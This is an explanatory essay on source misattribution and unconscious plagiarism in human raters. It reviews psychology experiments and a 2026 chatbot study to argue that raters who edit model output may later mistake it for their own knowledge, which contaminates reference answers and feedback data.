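# Source misattribution in human raters and contamination of feedback data

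## What is source misattribution, and where can it enter human feedback?

Source misattribution is a memory error in which a person remembers some content but assigns it to the wrong origin. Psychologists have studied it in eyewitnesses, in readers of fiction, and in people who mistake a remembered idea of someone else's for a new one of their own (cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism). It may also matter to companies that build AI systems, because they train and test their models partly on the judgements of raters. A rater here is anyone whose judgement of model output is recorded as data, whether they are called a labeler, annotator, grader or overseer. Raters spend much of their working time reading what models write. If they remember some of it and later mistake it for their own view, their judgement partly repeats the model's output while appearing to be a second opinion.

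Suppose that on Monday a rater is asked to improve a model's answer about the Suez Canal. The answer gives 1859 as the year the canal opened, but digging began that year and the canal opened in 1869. The rater cuts a rambling paragraph and fixes two clumsy sentences but leaves the date alone. The next week, she has to write a "reference answer" on the canal from scratch, which the company will use to grade models. She writes that the canal opened in 1859. She hasn't looked at the old answer again, and if a manager asked about the date, she would sincerely say she has known it since school. When the company grades the model, it marks the wrong date as correct because it matches her reference answer.

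The case is invented, and no published study seems to have followed working raters over weeks to find out how often this happens, so the evidence has to come from other tasks. The closest match is research on what people learn from stories. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing true and false claims about the real world, then gave them a general knowledge test. The readers used both the true and the false claims in their answers, and reading a story repeatedly strengthened the effect. A week later, the effect was strongest for claims that had also come up in the first test, so using a claim once may help to fix it in memory.

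The readers knew that they were drawing on the stories, but reading a fact in a story also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with false answers that people rarely gave without reading the story. So the rater in the Suez case could remember reading the same date in the model's text on Monday and still think she already knew it.

Hiring raters who know the subject may not help much either. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people read stories containing errors and then repeated those errors on questions they had earlier answered correctly, including ones they had answered with the highest confidence. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they had not. Both studies used fiction and a quiz, and their participants only read, whereas the rater also edited. Going by the theory, the editing probably makes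 her case worse.

### How people work out where a memory came from

The standard account of these errors is the source monitoring framework, set out in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993). Source monitoring is the mental process of deciding where a remembered idea or fact came from. The framework's central claim is that memories carry no label naming their source, so people have to infer it from whatever else comes to mind with the memory. In *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, Gingerich and Sullivan (2013) reviewed two decades of research on cryptomnesia and judged the framework the most plausible explanation of it.

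Item memory is knowing that one has met something before, and source memory is knowing where it came from. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* gives the example of a person who remembers enjoying a dish but has no idea which restaurant served it. Source memory is harder than item memory, and poor attention at the time of learning damages it more than it damages recognition. Often there was never a clear source to store. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* describes someone who watches a weather report and comes to believe that it will rain. The belief could have come from seeing the map, from the presenter's word, or from the viewer's own inference.

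People infer where a memory came from using several kinds of evidence. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, list details of place and time, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning, emotion, and traces of the mental work involved in thinking about the thing. If someone remembers the sound of a news story and no pictures, it probably came from the radio. On average, memories of things a person saw or heard have more sensory detail and fewer traces of deliberate thinking than memories of things the person thought up. The inference is usually right, but it is sometimes wrong because there are exceptions to these patterns. For example, some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, as Johnson and Mitchell note in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*.

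People make most of these attributions quickly and without deliberation, but sometimes they search for further information and reason about it more slowly. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People tend to make this effort when a mistake would have serious consequences. A rater with a queue of tasks and no reason to wonder about a date will probably not make it.

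When people have little evidence about where something came from, they rely on familiarity and on fluency, which is how easily something comes to mind or reads. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI writing tools. Earlier research found that people mistake fluent processing for a sign that they produced the content themselves, and language models write very fluent text. The tools also put the model's words into the user's document, where the user edits them until they look like the user's own writing. According to the framework, that should make the sources harder to tell apart.

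For the Suez rater, most of the useful evidence is weak. The model's text and her own appeared in the same typeface, in the same tool, at the same desk, and Monday was one working day among many. She does have a trace of mental effort, because she did work on that passage, and effort is one of the main signs by which people recognise a thought as theirs. Experiments by Stark and colleagues (2007), which *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises, support this. People who had improved someone else's idea were more likely to claim it later as their own, but people who had only imagined the idea were not. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* found in three experiments that perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people try to remember all affect how readily they take other people's responses for their own.

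Garrison and colleagues found evidence against this worry. They gave 45 people well-known word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes leaving out the second word for the participants to supply. When participants later mistook the source, they more often credited their own word to the experimenter than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember having thought of something, so a memory without any trace of effort seems to have come from outside. If so, a rater who had only read the date would tend to credit the model with it. Editing would weaken this protection, because the rater would then remember some effort. The participants were also tested right after each batch of words, and the result might differ after a week. Still, source errors can run in both directions, and some raters will credit the model with their own ideas.

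### The kinds of feedback at issue

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce what raters prefer. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on the method, that developers rely on it because nobody can write down a precise formula for a good answer, and people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In the usual task, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks which is better, perhaps on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Developers often reduce this to a preference label, which records that the rater judged one response better than the other. They want these labels on output from the current family of models, and a typical contract with a data supplier runs for about six weeks, with a new batch every week. A rater who stays for the whole contract therefore reads a lot of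 one model family's writing. Companies also pay people to write answers themselves, as in the Suez case.

A reward model is a second model that developers train on preference labels to predict which response raters would prefer. Its predictions replace raters' judgments while the main model trains, because that training produces far too many responses for people to read. The common version, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each response a score r and puts the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The probability is one half when the scores are equal and moves closer to 0 or 1 as the gap between them widens. The main model then learns to produce responses that score well.

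Debate is a method for overseeing AI on questions the overseer could not settle alone. AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks a winner. Its supporters hope that a judge can recognise a flaw in an argument once an opponent points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone.

A red team is a group of people who try to make a model fail so that its developers can find and fix the failures. For example, they might look for wording that gets the model to give dangerous instructions. Developers also learn from how many red-teamers find each weakness, since one that several people find separately is presumably easy to find.

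### When exposure does harm

Exposure means having seen a model's output, suggestion or argument on a matter before judging it. When a rater compares two responses, exposure is part of the task. She has to read the responses to judge them, and they are meant to influence her. If reading them convinces her that one is better, the comparison has worked. Exposure does harm only when someone later treats her judgement as independent of the model.

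Source misattribution can enter through the Suez reference answer. The company uses this answer to check the model, and the check is useful only if the rater would have written the same thing without Monday's task. An independent judgement is one the rater would have made without seeing the content that the judgement is later used to check or counted alongside. Contamination is the part of a supposedly independent judgement that comes from exposure to that content, whether or not the rater is aware of it.

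Whether feedback is independent in this sense depends on what it is used for. Monday's edit is a good record of how the rater thinks the answer should read, but poor evidence that the canal opened in 1859. One person can also hold two roles that may conflict. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. The concern is that the model will flatter the prompt's author. This is a different problem from memory, but it also comes from treating someone already involved in the exchange as an outside judge of it.

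Source misattribution can occur even when the remembered information is true. If the model had given the right year and the rater had learned it from Monday's text, her reference answer would be correct but not independent of the model. The company would have a good answer key for that question, but it would be wrong to count the match between model and key as evidence that two sources had reached the year independently.

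The definition also depends on what this rater would have written if she had not seen the content on Monday, which nobody can observe in a single case. She might have made the same mistake anyway, since 1859 is a real date in the canal's history and easy to confuse with the opening. Only a comparison between people who saw the content and people who did not can separate the two possibilities. Marsh and colleagues could link false answers to the stories because they knew how rarely people gave those answers without reading the stories.

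The words "would have been the same" also suggest that the rater has a settled answer that exposure could change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have none and construct their responses on the spot from cues in the task, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. When judgements are this unstable, a changed answer from one person is weak evidence that exposure affected it. It is more sensible to define independence statistically, so that a group's judgements are independent of some content if seeing it does not change the distribution of the group's answers. Dates and other facts are easier to handle because more people have a definite answer to begin with.

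### Five other routes to the same record

If a reference answer repeats the model's mistake, the answer alone is not enough to tell whether source misattribution caused it. At least five other causes can produce similar data, and they differ in what the rater could report about them.

| Effect | What happens | Example | Could the rater report it if asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source misattribution | The rater remembers the content and assigns it to herself instead of the model | She recalls 1859 from Monday's text and believes she knew it from school | No. She gives the wrong origin in good faith |
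| Anchoring | A figure that the rater has seen pulls her own estimate towards it | She does not know the date, has seen the model's 1859, and guesses 1861 | Seldom. She may remember the figure but not feel its pull |
| Honest persuasion | The model gives reasons and the rater accepts them | The model argues for 1859 and she finds the argument convincing | Yes, for as long as she remembers the argument and who made it |
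| Deliberate copying | The rater takes the answer from a chatbot and submits it as her own | She asks a chatbot about the canal and pastes in the reply | Yes, though she may have good reason not to |
| Learned habits | Long exposure shapes how the rater writes or judges, with no single output behind it | After months of ratings she opens every answer with a summary and a bulleted list | In part. She can describe the habit, but may not know where she got it |
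| Choice blindness | The rater fails to notice that someone has replaced her stated choice, and defends the replacement | She picks the response with the right date, the next page shows the other one as her pick, and she explains why it is better | Usually not |

The last column matters because the easiest way to look for contamination is to ask raters about it. A question such as "did the model influence this answer?" will pick up persuasion, some habits, and copying by people who are willing to admit it, but it will mostly miss the rest. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none of them mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist. Raters are likely to miss anchoring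 in much the same way. In Wu's own experiment on choice blindness, raters let 91% of swapped choices pass. Those raters were wrong about what they had chosen, whereas someone who misattributes a source can be right about what she thinks and wrong only about where it came from.

Persuasion is the hardest of the five to distinguish from misattribution, and psychologists themselves sometimes blur the two. *Changing Memories and Changing Minds* collects examples of researchers describing false memories as the result of persuasion, as when Belli and Loftus wrote that people "can be persuaded to remember events that never took place". In principle, a persuaded rater has changed her mind for a reason she can name, so a colleague can examine that reason and perhaps talk her out of her new view. But she may remember the conclusion and forget the argument. Suppose the model convinced her on Monday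 that the canal opened in 1859, and by the next week she remembers only the date. She has moved from the table's persuasion row to its misattribution row without anything new happening to her, and the answer she would give a manager about where she got the date has changed from true to false.

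## How often do people take others' ideas for their own, and why?

Most of what psychologists know about this error comes from an experimental design that Alan Brown and Dana Murphy introduced in 1989. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the psychologist Ronald Kellogg's description of it. Students in groups of four took turns naming members of a category, such as kinds of bird. Each student then tried to list only the items she had named herself, which psychologists call the recall-own task. Finally, in the generate-new task, she tried to name members of the category that nobody in the group had mentioned.

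Three quarters of the students listed at least one of someone else's items as their own, and 70% offered at least one old item as new. Each student had many chances to make these errors, so the rate per response was much lower, at about 3% to 9%, as Preston and Wegner (2007) report in *The Eureka Error*. The 9% comes from the generate-new task, as Elliman (2009) notes in *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism*. Almost all of the repeated items came from other students rather than from the student's own earlier answers, so people seem to keep better track of what they have said than of what they have heard.

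Some of these matches could be due to chance. A student who needs another bird may say "robin" because robins are common, whether or not her neighbour said it ten minutes ago. The number of matches should therefore be compared with how often people would name the same items without having heard them. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) reports that Brown and Murphy's students exceeded chance in both tasks.

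In *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism*, Tenpenny and colleagues (1998) had people read and produce fictitious members of some categories, to make chance matches less likely. Participants repeated real items more often than chance would predict, but they did not repeat the fictitious ones. Perhaps people mainly adopt content that fits what they already know. If so, a rater would adopt 1859 more easily than a date with no connection to the Suez Canal.

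Brown and Murphy also required the students to list as many items as they had originally given. Hollins and colleagues object that people who run out of memories will then guess, and may even write down answers they know are someone else's. Marsh and Bower's *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) had the same requirement, and its word-search puzzle produced substantially more errors than the category task had. In later experiments at the University of Plymouth, people could leave spaces blank in the recall-own task, but they still made errors.

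### What happens when people improve an idea

Someone accused of plagiarism has usually thought about the idea and developed it, not just heard it once. The Plymouth researchers Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) wanted to reproduce this in the laboratory. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, they had groups of four think up unusual uses for everyday objects. The participants then pictured and rated a quarter of the ideas, wrote improvements to another quarter, listened again to a third quarter, and did nothing with the rest. A week later they tried to list their own ideas, and then to produce new ones.

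Picturing an idea and improving it both helped people remember their own ideas by about the same amount, but only improving led them to claim more of other people's ideas as their own. The pattern was the same when the researchers offered money for avoiding the error.

*Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) summarises the experiments that followed. Improving an idea once can triple the number of false claims of ownership, and improving it twice has multiplied them by up to 13. The effect grows with the delay before the test. Picturing an idea does not raise false claims, even when people do it repeatedly or the test comes later.

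The baseline rates behind these multiples are low. Elliman reports that people in a 2007 experiment claimed 8.8% of the other people's ideas they had improved, against 3.1% of those they had only heard again. In Perfect and Stark's two experiments, each participant had 12 ideas from other people in each condition. In the first experiment, participants later claimed an average of 0.26 of the 12 ideas they had left alone (about 2%) and about 1.36 of the 12 they had improved for a given user (about 11%).

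| Experiment | What the percentage measures | Not improved | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark and Perfect's 2007 experiment, as Elliman reports it | Share of other people's ideas that participants claimed | 3% | 9% |
| Perfect and Stark, unusual uses for objects | Share of other people's ideas that participants claimed | 2% | 11% |
| Perfect and Stark, ideas about student life | Share of other people's ideas that participants claimed | 5% | 13% |
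| Perfect and Stark, unusual uses for objects | Share of the old ideas listed as "own" that were someone else's | 16% | 36% |
| Perfect and Stark, ideas about student life | Share of the old ideas listed as "own" that were someone else's | 27% | 41% |

The last two rows look much worse than the others because people remember few ideas of any kind after a week. They falsely claimed only about one in eight of the improved ideas, but those claims made up around two fifths of the improved ideas they listed as their own. Memory still helped them a good deal. Three quarters of the ideas came from other people, so listing ideas at random would have been wrong 75% of the time. If the base rate were 2%, the multiple of 13 would mean that people claimed about a quarter of the ideas they had improved twice.

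In the generate-new task, improving an idea does not raise errors, and in the 2005 experiment it lowered them, as did picturing the idea. Perfect and Stark say the series as a whole shows no effect on this task, but add that errors tend to fall, though the drop is not always statistically significant. In their own first experiment, people repeated an average of 1.23 ideas they had left alone, and between 0.38 and 0.73 ideas from each of the other conditions. The second experiment found no reliable difference.

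The two tasks probably differ because they require different judgements. Working on an idea makes it easier to recognise from last week. Recognising it is enough to reject it when the task is to produce something new, but not enough to identify who thought of it.

An older study that Elliman describes is closer to the Suez case, which involved a date in a reference answer, than the task of thinking up uses for a brick. Wicklund, Reuter and Schiffmann (1988) asked people to translate or summarise simple but fairly unfamiliar ideas, then measured how much they claimed to have known the ideas already. The researchers suggested that people claim this more strongly the more they feel they have put the idea into a new form. A rater who rewrites a model's paragraph is also putting its ideas into a new form.

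### Why improving has this effect

One possible explanation is that improving an idea strengthens the memory of it, and people assume that their strongest memories are of their own ideas. Marsh and Bower turned this into a model with two thresholds. A person judges an item to be new if her memory of it is weaker than the lower threshold, her partner's if it falls between the two, and her own if it is stronger than the upper one. So she will claim her partner's idea if something makes her memory of it unusually strong.

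Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to claim another's idea as their own when their memory of it is strong. Elliman describes a 1995 study in which Marsh and Landau measured how quickly people recognised items as words, a sign of how active the items are in memory. People had stronger memories of the partner's items they later claimed than of those they didn't. They also made more false claims if they had given their own answers 20 minutes before a computer gave its answers, so that their memories of their own answers were older and weaker.

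But memory strength cannot account for the Plymouth results. Picturing an idea helps people recall their own ideas as much as improving it does, so both should strengthen memory about equally, yet only improving an idea leads to more false claims. Hollins and colleagues also found that, of the items that came to mind when people tried to list their own, they wrongly accepted a larger share of those nobody had given than of those their partner had given. The strength model predicts the opposite, since a partner's items should be stronger in memory than items that never came up.

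Stark and Perfect tested whether people claim ideas they have improved because the improvements add detail, which might make a memory feel more like one's own. They had people picture ideas that someone else had already improved. The participants claimed these ideas as their own no more often than ideas they had left alone.

People might also claim improved ideas because they prefer to claim good ones. In another experiment, Perfect and Stark told participants that a panel had rated their group's ideas, although the ratings were arbitrary. Ideas rated "excellent" or "satisfactory" needed no improvement, while "very good" ideas needed one and "good" ideas needed three. In the recall-own task, false claims rose with the number of improvements, and the ratings made no difference.

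Perfect and Stark (2012) tested whether people mistake ideas they have improved for their own because the ideas are personally relevant to them. Someone who improves the idea of using a brick as a doorstop might imagine it in her own hallway, painted to match her walls. A week later, remembering those details could lead her to think the idea was hers. The researchers therefore asked students to improve some ideas for their own use and others for use by someone over 65. In the first experiment, 27 students worked on unusual uses for objects. In the second, 29 worked on ways to improve their course, their university's facilities, the city centre and student life.

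Whether participants improved ideas for themselves or for an older person made almost no difference. In the first experiment, other people's ideas made up 36.6% of the old ideas that participants listed as their own after improving them for themselves, and 36.2% after improving them for an older person. In the second, the figures were 41.5% and 41.1%. The samples were small, and participants may still have drawn on their own tastes when improving ideas for someone else. But if personal relevance were the main cause, the gap should have been much larger.

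Perfect and Stark favour the explanation that people confuse improving an idea with creating it. Both leave a memory of mental work, which people normally use to recognise their own ideas. After improving someone else's idea, they have the same kind of memory for that idea too. Elliman's own experiment with 37 participants fits this account. People falsely claimed more of a partner's ideas after improving them, but not after reading them aloud. Elliman had expected reading aloud to have this effect as well, because people would remember the ideas in their own voice.

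Perfect and Stark reach this explanation largely by ruling out the others. Their experiments do not measure what people rely on when they claim an idea. Preston and Wegner tested the role of mental effort more directly, by changing how much effort people felt while keeping the ideas the same.

### Effort that people misread

Preston and Wegner had 26 students work in pairs, taking turns to solve anagrams such as OLCKC (CLOCK). Both partners saw each anagram for four seconds and then saw its solution. They had to squeeze a handgrip while a red dot was on the screen, which could be during the anagram, the solution, both, or neither. Squeezing during the anagram and relaxing when the solution appeared roughly matches how it feels to work something out.

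Afterwards the students took a surprise memory test. The researchers counted a false claim only if a student said that her partner's anagram had come up on her own turn and was fairly sure she had solved it. Students falsely claimed 10.5% of their partner's anagrams when they had squeezed during the problem and relaxed at the solution. The rates for the other three patterns were between 2.8% and 6.2%.

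In a second experiment with 51 students, the effort came from reading pale yellow letters on a grey background. When the problem was in yellow and the solution in easily read black, students falsely claimed 8.8% of their partner's anagrams, compared with about 6% for the other colour combinations. Students who found the yellow letters harder to read made more false claims for anagrams with a yellow problem and a black solution. In a third experiment, the extra false claims disappeared when students had to report the colour of the letters after each anagram, presumably because this reminded them where the effort had come from.

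The students may have silently solved some of their partner's anagrams and only forgotten whose turn it was. Preston and Wegner think this unlikely, because the pattern that raised false claims did not help students solve the anagrams on their own turns. They also reject the idea that squeezing the grip distracted students from noticing the source. If it had, students should have made the most errors when they squeezed while the solution was on the screen, since they later had to identify its source.

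Preston and Wegner present this finding as evidence against source confusion. It counts against distraction as the cause, but it fits the broader source monitoring framework, which already holds that people judge where a memory came from partly by traces of mental work. A rater might have a similar experience if she struggles with a hard question and then reads a clear answer from the model. That is only a guess, since Preston and Wegner used only anagrams and note that the effect could be specific to that task.

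### Credible sources and similar partners

How much people trust a source affects how often they repeat its ideas when asked for new ones. In a 1999 experiment that Elliman describes, Bink, Marsh, Hicks and Howard gave people ideas for reducing traffic accidents and attributed them to either town planners or students. When the participants later had to suggest new ideas, they repeated 13% of the planners' ideas and 8% of the students'. The difference disappeared if they had thought of an implication of each idea when they first heard it.

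Perfect, Field and Jones (2009), in *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, tested the effects of trust in the source and improvement of ideas in one experiment. Each participant discussed health and the environment with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner claimed to be a master's student in one of the two subjects but gave the same ideas either way. In the generate-new task, participants repeated more of the partner's ideas on the subject the partner claimed to know, whether or not they had improved them. In the recall-own task, participants were more likely to falsely claim an idea as their own if they had improved it, but the partner's supposed expertise had no effect.

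If these results apply to raters, a rater who trusts a model would be more likely to offer its ideas as new, while one who edits its text would be more likely to remember the ideas as her own.

Similarity between partners also matters. *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* (2016) discusses two findings from *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*: people claimed more ideas from a partner of their own sex than from one of the other sex, and more when they recalled the ideas alone than with the partner present. Jarrett (2016) gives the usual explanation in *You're more likely to be (unintentionally) plagiarised*, which is that people confuse their ideas with those of someone who resembles them. A language model has no sex, so only the general point about similarity could apply to it. But raters often work without the source of an idea in front of them, as did the people who recalled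 ideas alone.

### Giving one's own ideas away

The word "plagiarism" suggests theft, and some psychologists have treated the error as self-serving. Hollins and colleagues cite studies by Ross and Sicoly in which people estimated their share of joint work, such as housework between spouses, and the partners' estimates often added up to more than 100%. But researchers who use only a recall-own task, which asks people to recall just their own ideas, can't observe people crediting their ideas to someone else, so they may have missed the opposite error.

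Hollins and colleagues asked people to list their partner's ideas as well as their own. Forty students worked in pairs to think of words starting with pairs of letters such as BE, did Sudoku puzzles for three minutes, and then tried to recall the words. When they listed their own words, 6.5% were actually their partner's. When they listed their partner's words, 17.4% were actually their own. In another experiment, which used categories such as fruit and furniture, the figures after a week were 13.4% and 30.6%.

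People remember their own ideas better, so more of those ideas come to mind whichever list they are trying to write. This pattern therefore does not mean that they prefer to credit others. When Hollins and colleagues grouped the ideas by who had come up with them, they found no reliable difference in how often people put their own ideas and their partner's on the wrong list. In the experiment with pairs of letters, people misplaced 11.3% of their own recalled words and 16.9% of their partner's, a difference that could easily be chance.

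Another of their experiments looked at why delay makes these errors worse. People tried to list their own items but also wrote down anything else that came to mind, putting items they thought were not theirs in a separate column. People tested after a day wrote down about 35 of their partner's 64 items and wrongly kept fewer than three as their own. Those tested after a week wrote down about 29 of their partner's items but kept more than eight. The errors increased because people had become worse at recognising whose items they were, not because they thought of their partner's items more often.

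Whether raters have edited the text may matter a great deal. Perfect, Field and Jones also asked people to recall their partner's ideas. People more often credited their own ideas to their partner than claimed their partner's as their own, except when they had improved the ideas, in which case claiming was more common. Garrison and colleagues' results with word pairs, which nobody improved, fit the pattern for unimproved ideas.

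The share of ideas each person contributed may also matter. In experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997), people who had supplied more of the original ideas claimed more of other people's ideas as their own and credited fewer of their own to others. One explanation is that someone who cannot remember where an idea came from guesses that it came from whoever said the most. A model usually writes far more than the rater who corrects it, so a rater who guesses this way would tend to credit the model, and would usually be right.

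### How far the results apply to raters

Nearly all of these participants were students, many at Plymouth, and some of the experiments had fewer than 30 people. Participants usually dealt with a few dozen ideas in one session. A rater may read far more in a week, which could make any single answer harder to remember but could also expose her to the same claim many times. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

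The stakes were also low. Raters are paid and can lose their jobs for careless work, so they may take more care than a student listing uses for a brick. But the recall-own task tells people to think about where each idea came from, and raters writing reference answers get no such instruction. Marsh, Landau and Hicks found that people made more source errors when they were busy solving problems than when they were asked to identify sources. People also repeated more old ideas as new when under time pressure. Both conditions are common in rating work, so the laboratory figures could understate how often raters make these errors.

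The largest difference between these experiments and rating is that participants produced ideas, while raters often give verdicts. If someone lists a painted brick doorstop with a cork base as her own idea, and her neighbour suggested the same thing last week, memory is a much more likely explanation than coincidence. But if a rater prefers response B, and she saw a model prefer it last week, the match is weak evidence that she remembered it, because two random choices between two responses would match half the time. The rater also has both responses in front of her, so she can reach a verdict without remembering an earlier one.

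Source misattribution could still affect a rater's reasons for her judgment. She might mark a response down for giving the wrong date, sure that she learned the right one at school, when she read it in a model's answer the week before. The experiments are therefore most relevant to people who write reference answers, corrections and critiques. For preference labels, they support only an indirect concern that a rater may judge a response against something she learned from a model.

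## Do people mistake AI-generated content for their own?

Unlike the experiments described so far, one by Zindulka and colleagues used a language model. They presented it in 2026 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. They recruited 184 adults in the US and the UK through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Three quarters of them used tools like ChatGPT daily or several times a week.

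Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or how a family doctor can help older patients remember their medicine. For each problem they entered five ideas of one to three keywords. They had a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for half of the problems and worked alone on the rest. Then they wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again with the chatbot half of the time. One participant, for example, took the idea "Resilient Infrastructure" from the chatbot and then wrote, without help, about buildings and roads that can withstand storms.

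The software let participants using the chatbot paste its text and delete parts of it, but not type their own text. Participants working alone could not paste. This gave the researchers an unusually clear record of who wrote what, although people using the chatbot still chose what to ask it and which suggestions to keep.

About six days later, the participants came back and saw 60 sentences, 40 from their first session and 20 new ones, without the original keywords. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, answered the same question about the sentence itself, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fewer than one in ten had guessed beforehand that the session would test their memory.

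Participants recognised 87% of the sentences they had worked on. They were worse at identifying the sources, especially when they and the chatbot had shared the work. The percentages below are estimates from a regression.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Named the idea's source correctly | Named the sentence's source correctly | Confidence about the idea's source | How much more confident when right than when wrong |
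|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 | 5.0 points |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 | 1.7 points |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 | 0.8 points |

In the last row, participants did worse than chance. A week after writing up the chatbot's ideas in their own words, they claimed about 62% of them as their own. Similarly, people in the Plymouth experiments claimed more of a human partner's ideas after improving them.

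Someone who answered "mine" every time would have scored 100% in the first row and 0% on the chatbot's ideas, so the 92.4% in that row isn't enough to show good memory. A more informative comparison is how often people said "mine" about their own ideas and about the chatbot's. When they had written the sentence themselves, they claimed 92% of their own ideas and 62% of the chatbot's. When the chatbot had written it, they claimed 64% and 21%. So they did remember something about where the ideas came from, but who had written the sentence affected their answers about as much as who had come up with the idea.

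The test may explain part of this. Participants had to use a sentence, typically 26 words long, to judge the source of a few keywords they could no longer see. The phrase "underlying idea" is also vague. The person who turned "Resilient Infrastructure" into a sentence about buildings and roads may have thought the buildings and roads were the idea. If so, it was partly fair to call the idea their own. The experiment can't distinguish a disagreement about what counts as the idea from a false memory.

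### Confidence was little help

Participants showed almost no sign of knowing when they were wrong. When they had written up the chatbot's idea, their average confidence about the idea's source was 80 out of 100, only five points lower than when they had done everything alone. They were 0.8 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When they had written up the chatbot's idea, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was slightly negative, at −0.09.

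Participants' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy for sentences, which were on the screen, than for ideas. For sentences, they were 5.5 to 11 points more confident when they were right, depending on the condition. When they estimated at the end of the session how many sources they had named correctly, they overestimated their accuracy on average by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Those who thought they had done well on the ideas had not reliably done better than the others.

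A company could ask its raters how sure they are that each point in a reference answer is their own, and discard the points they are unsure about. If raters resemble these participants, this would remove misattributed points at a barely higher rate than genuine ones.

### Separating memory from guessing

Someone who correctly says that an idea came from the chatbot may remember the source or may have guessed. Psychologists separate memory from guessing with a multinomial model, which treats each answer as the result of a short series of steps and estimates the probability of each step from how often people give each answer.

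Researchers can distinguish forgetting an item, forgetting its source, and guessing if they first ask whether a person has seen the item and then ask about its source. Zindulka and colleagues asked their questions in this order. Asking only about the source does not provide enough information. *Adaptive memory* gives an example from research on how people remember words they have judged for relevance to survival. Some researchers had asked people only whether they had rated a word for survival, so a "no" could mean that the person had forgotten the word, had forgotten which task it belonged to, or was guessing.

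Their model has four probabilities, which they estimated separately for ideas and sentences:

| Symbol | Probability that a participant... | Ideas | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | recognises an item she worked on | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| s | remembers the source of an item she has recognised | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| β | guesses "AI" when she has recognised an item but forgotten its source | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| f | says she worked on an item that is in fact new | 0.29 | 0.29 |

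A participant calls a recognised chatbot idea her own only if she has forgotten its source and then guesses wrong. The probability of that is

(1 − s) × (1 − β) = (1 − 0.39) × (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.35.

The opposite error, crediting the chatbot with an idea of her own, has the probability

(1 − s) × β = (1 − 0.39) × 0.43 ≈ 0.26.

Of 1,000 ideas that came from the chatbot, participants would recognise 860 and remember the source of about 335. They would have to guess the source of the other 525, attributing about 226 to the AI and about 299 to themselves. They would therefore be right about the source of about 561 of the 860 ideas they recognised, but two in five of those right answers would be guesses.

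Some "mine" answers had nothing to do with the chatbot's ideas. Participants said they had worked on 29% of the new items. If they guessed the source of those items in the same way, calling 57% of the ideas their own, they would have claimed the idea behind about one in six of all new items (0.29 × 0.57 ≈ 0.17).

Guesses about sentences leaned the other way. By the same formulas, people had a 15% chance of mistaking a recognised chatbot sentence for their own and a 23% chance of attributing their own sentence to the chatbot. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people associate polished full sentences with chatbots, whereas a half-remembered idea feels like their own.

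The participants may also have inferred some sources from the text instead of remembering them. More than half mentioned using clues in the writing, such as tone, grammar, or British versus American spelling. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that such clues explain much, because people in other studies identified AI-written text only 50% to 55% of the time, far below the 80% to 90% that their own participants reached for sentences. But those other studies mostly asked people to judge strangers' writing, and people can probably recognise their own more easily. If so, s for sentences partly measures how well people know their own style.

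### Why the averages mislead

The value 0.35 does not describe any of the conditions well. People claimed about 62% of the chatbot's ideas as their own when they had written the sentence themselves, and about 21% when the chatbot had written it. They attributed about 8% of their own ideas to the chatbot when they had written the sentence and 36% when the chatbot had, while the model's figure is 26% for both. The model uses one value of s and one value of β for all of a participant's ideas, so it can't represent someone who guesses "mine" for one kind of sentence and "AI" for the other.

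A rough calculation from the published percentages shows how much this matters. If, for a given kind of sentence, people remember the source of their own ideas and the chatbot's ideas equally well, then s is how often they claim their own ideas minus how often they claim the chatbot's.

| Who wrote the sentence | Claimed own ideas | Claimed chatbot's ideas | Implied s | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
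| Participant | 92.4% | 62.3% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Chatbot | 64.0% | 20.7% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

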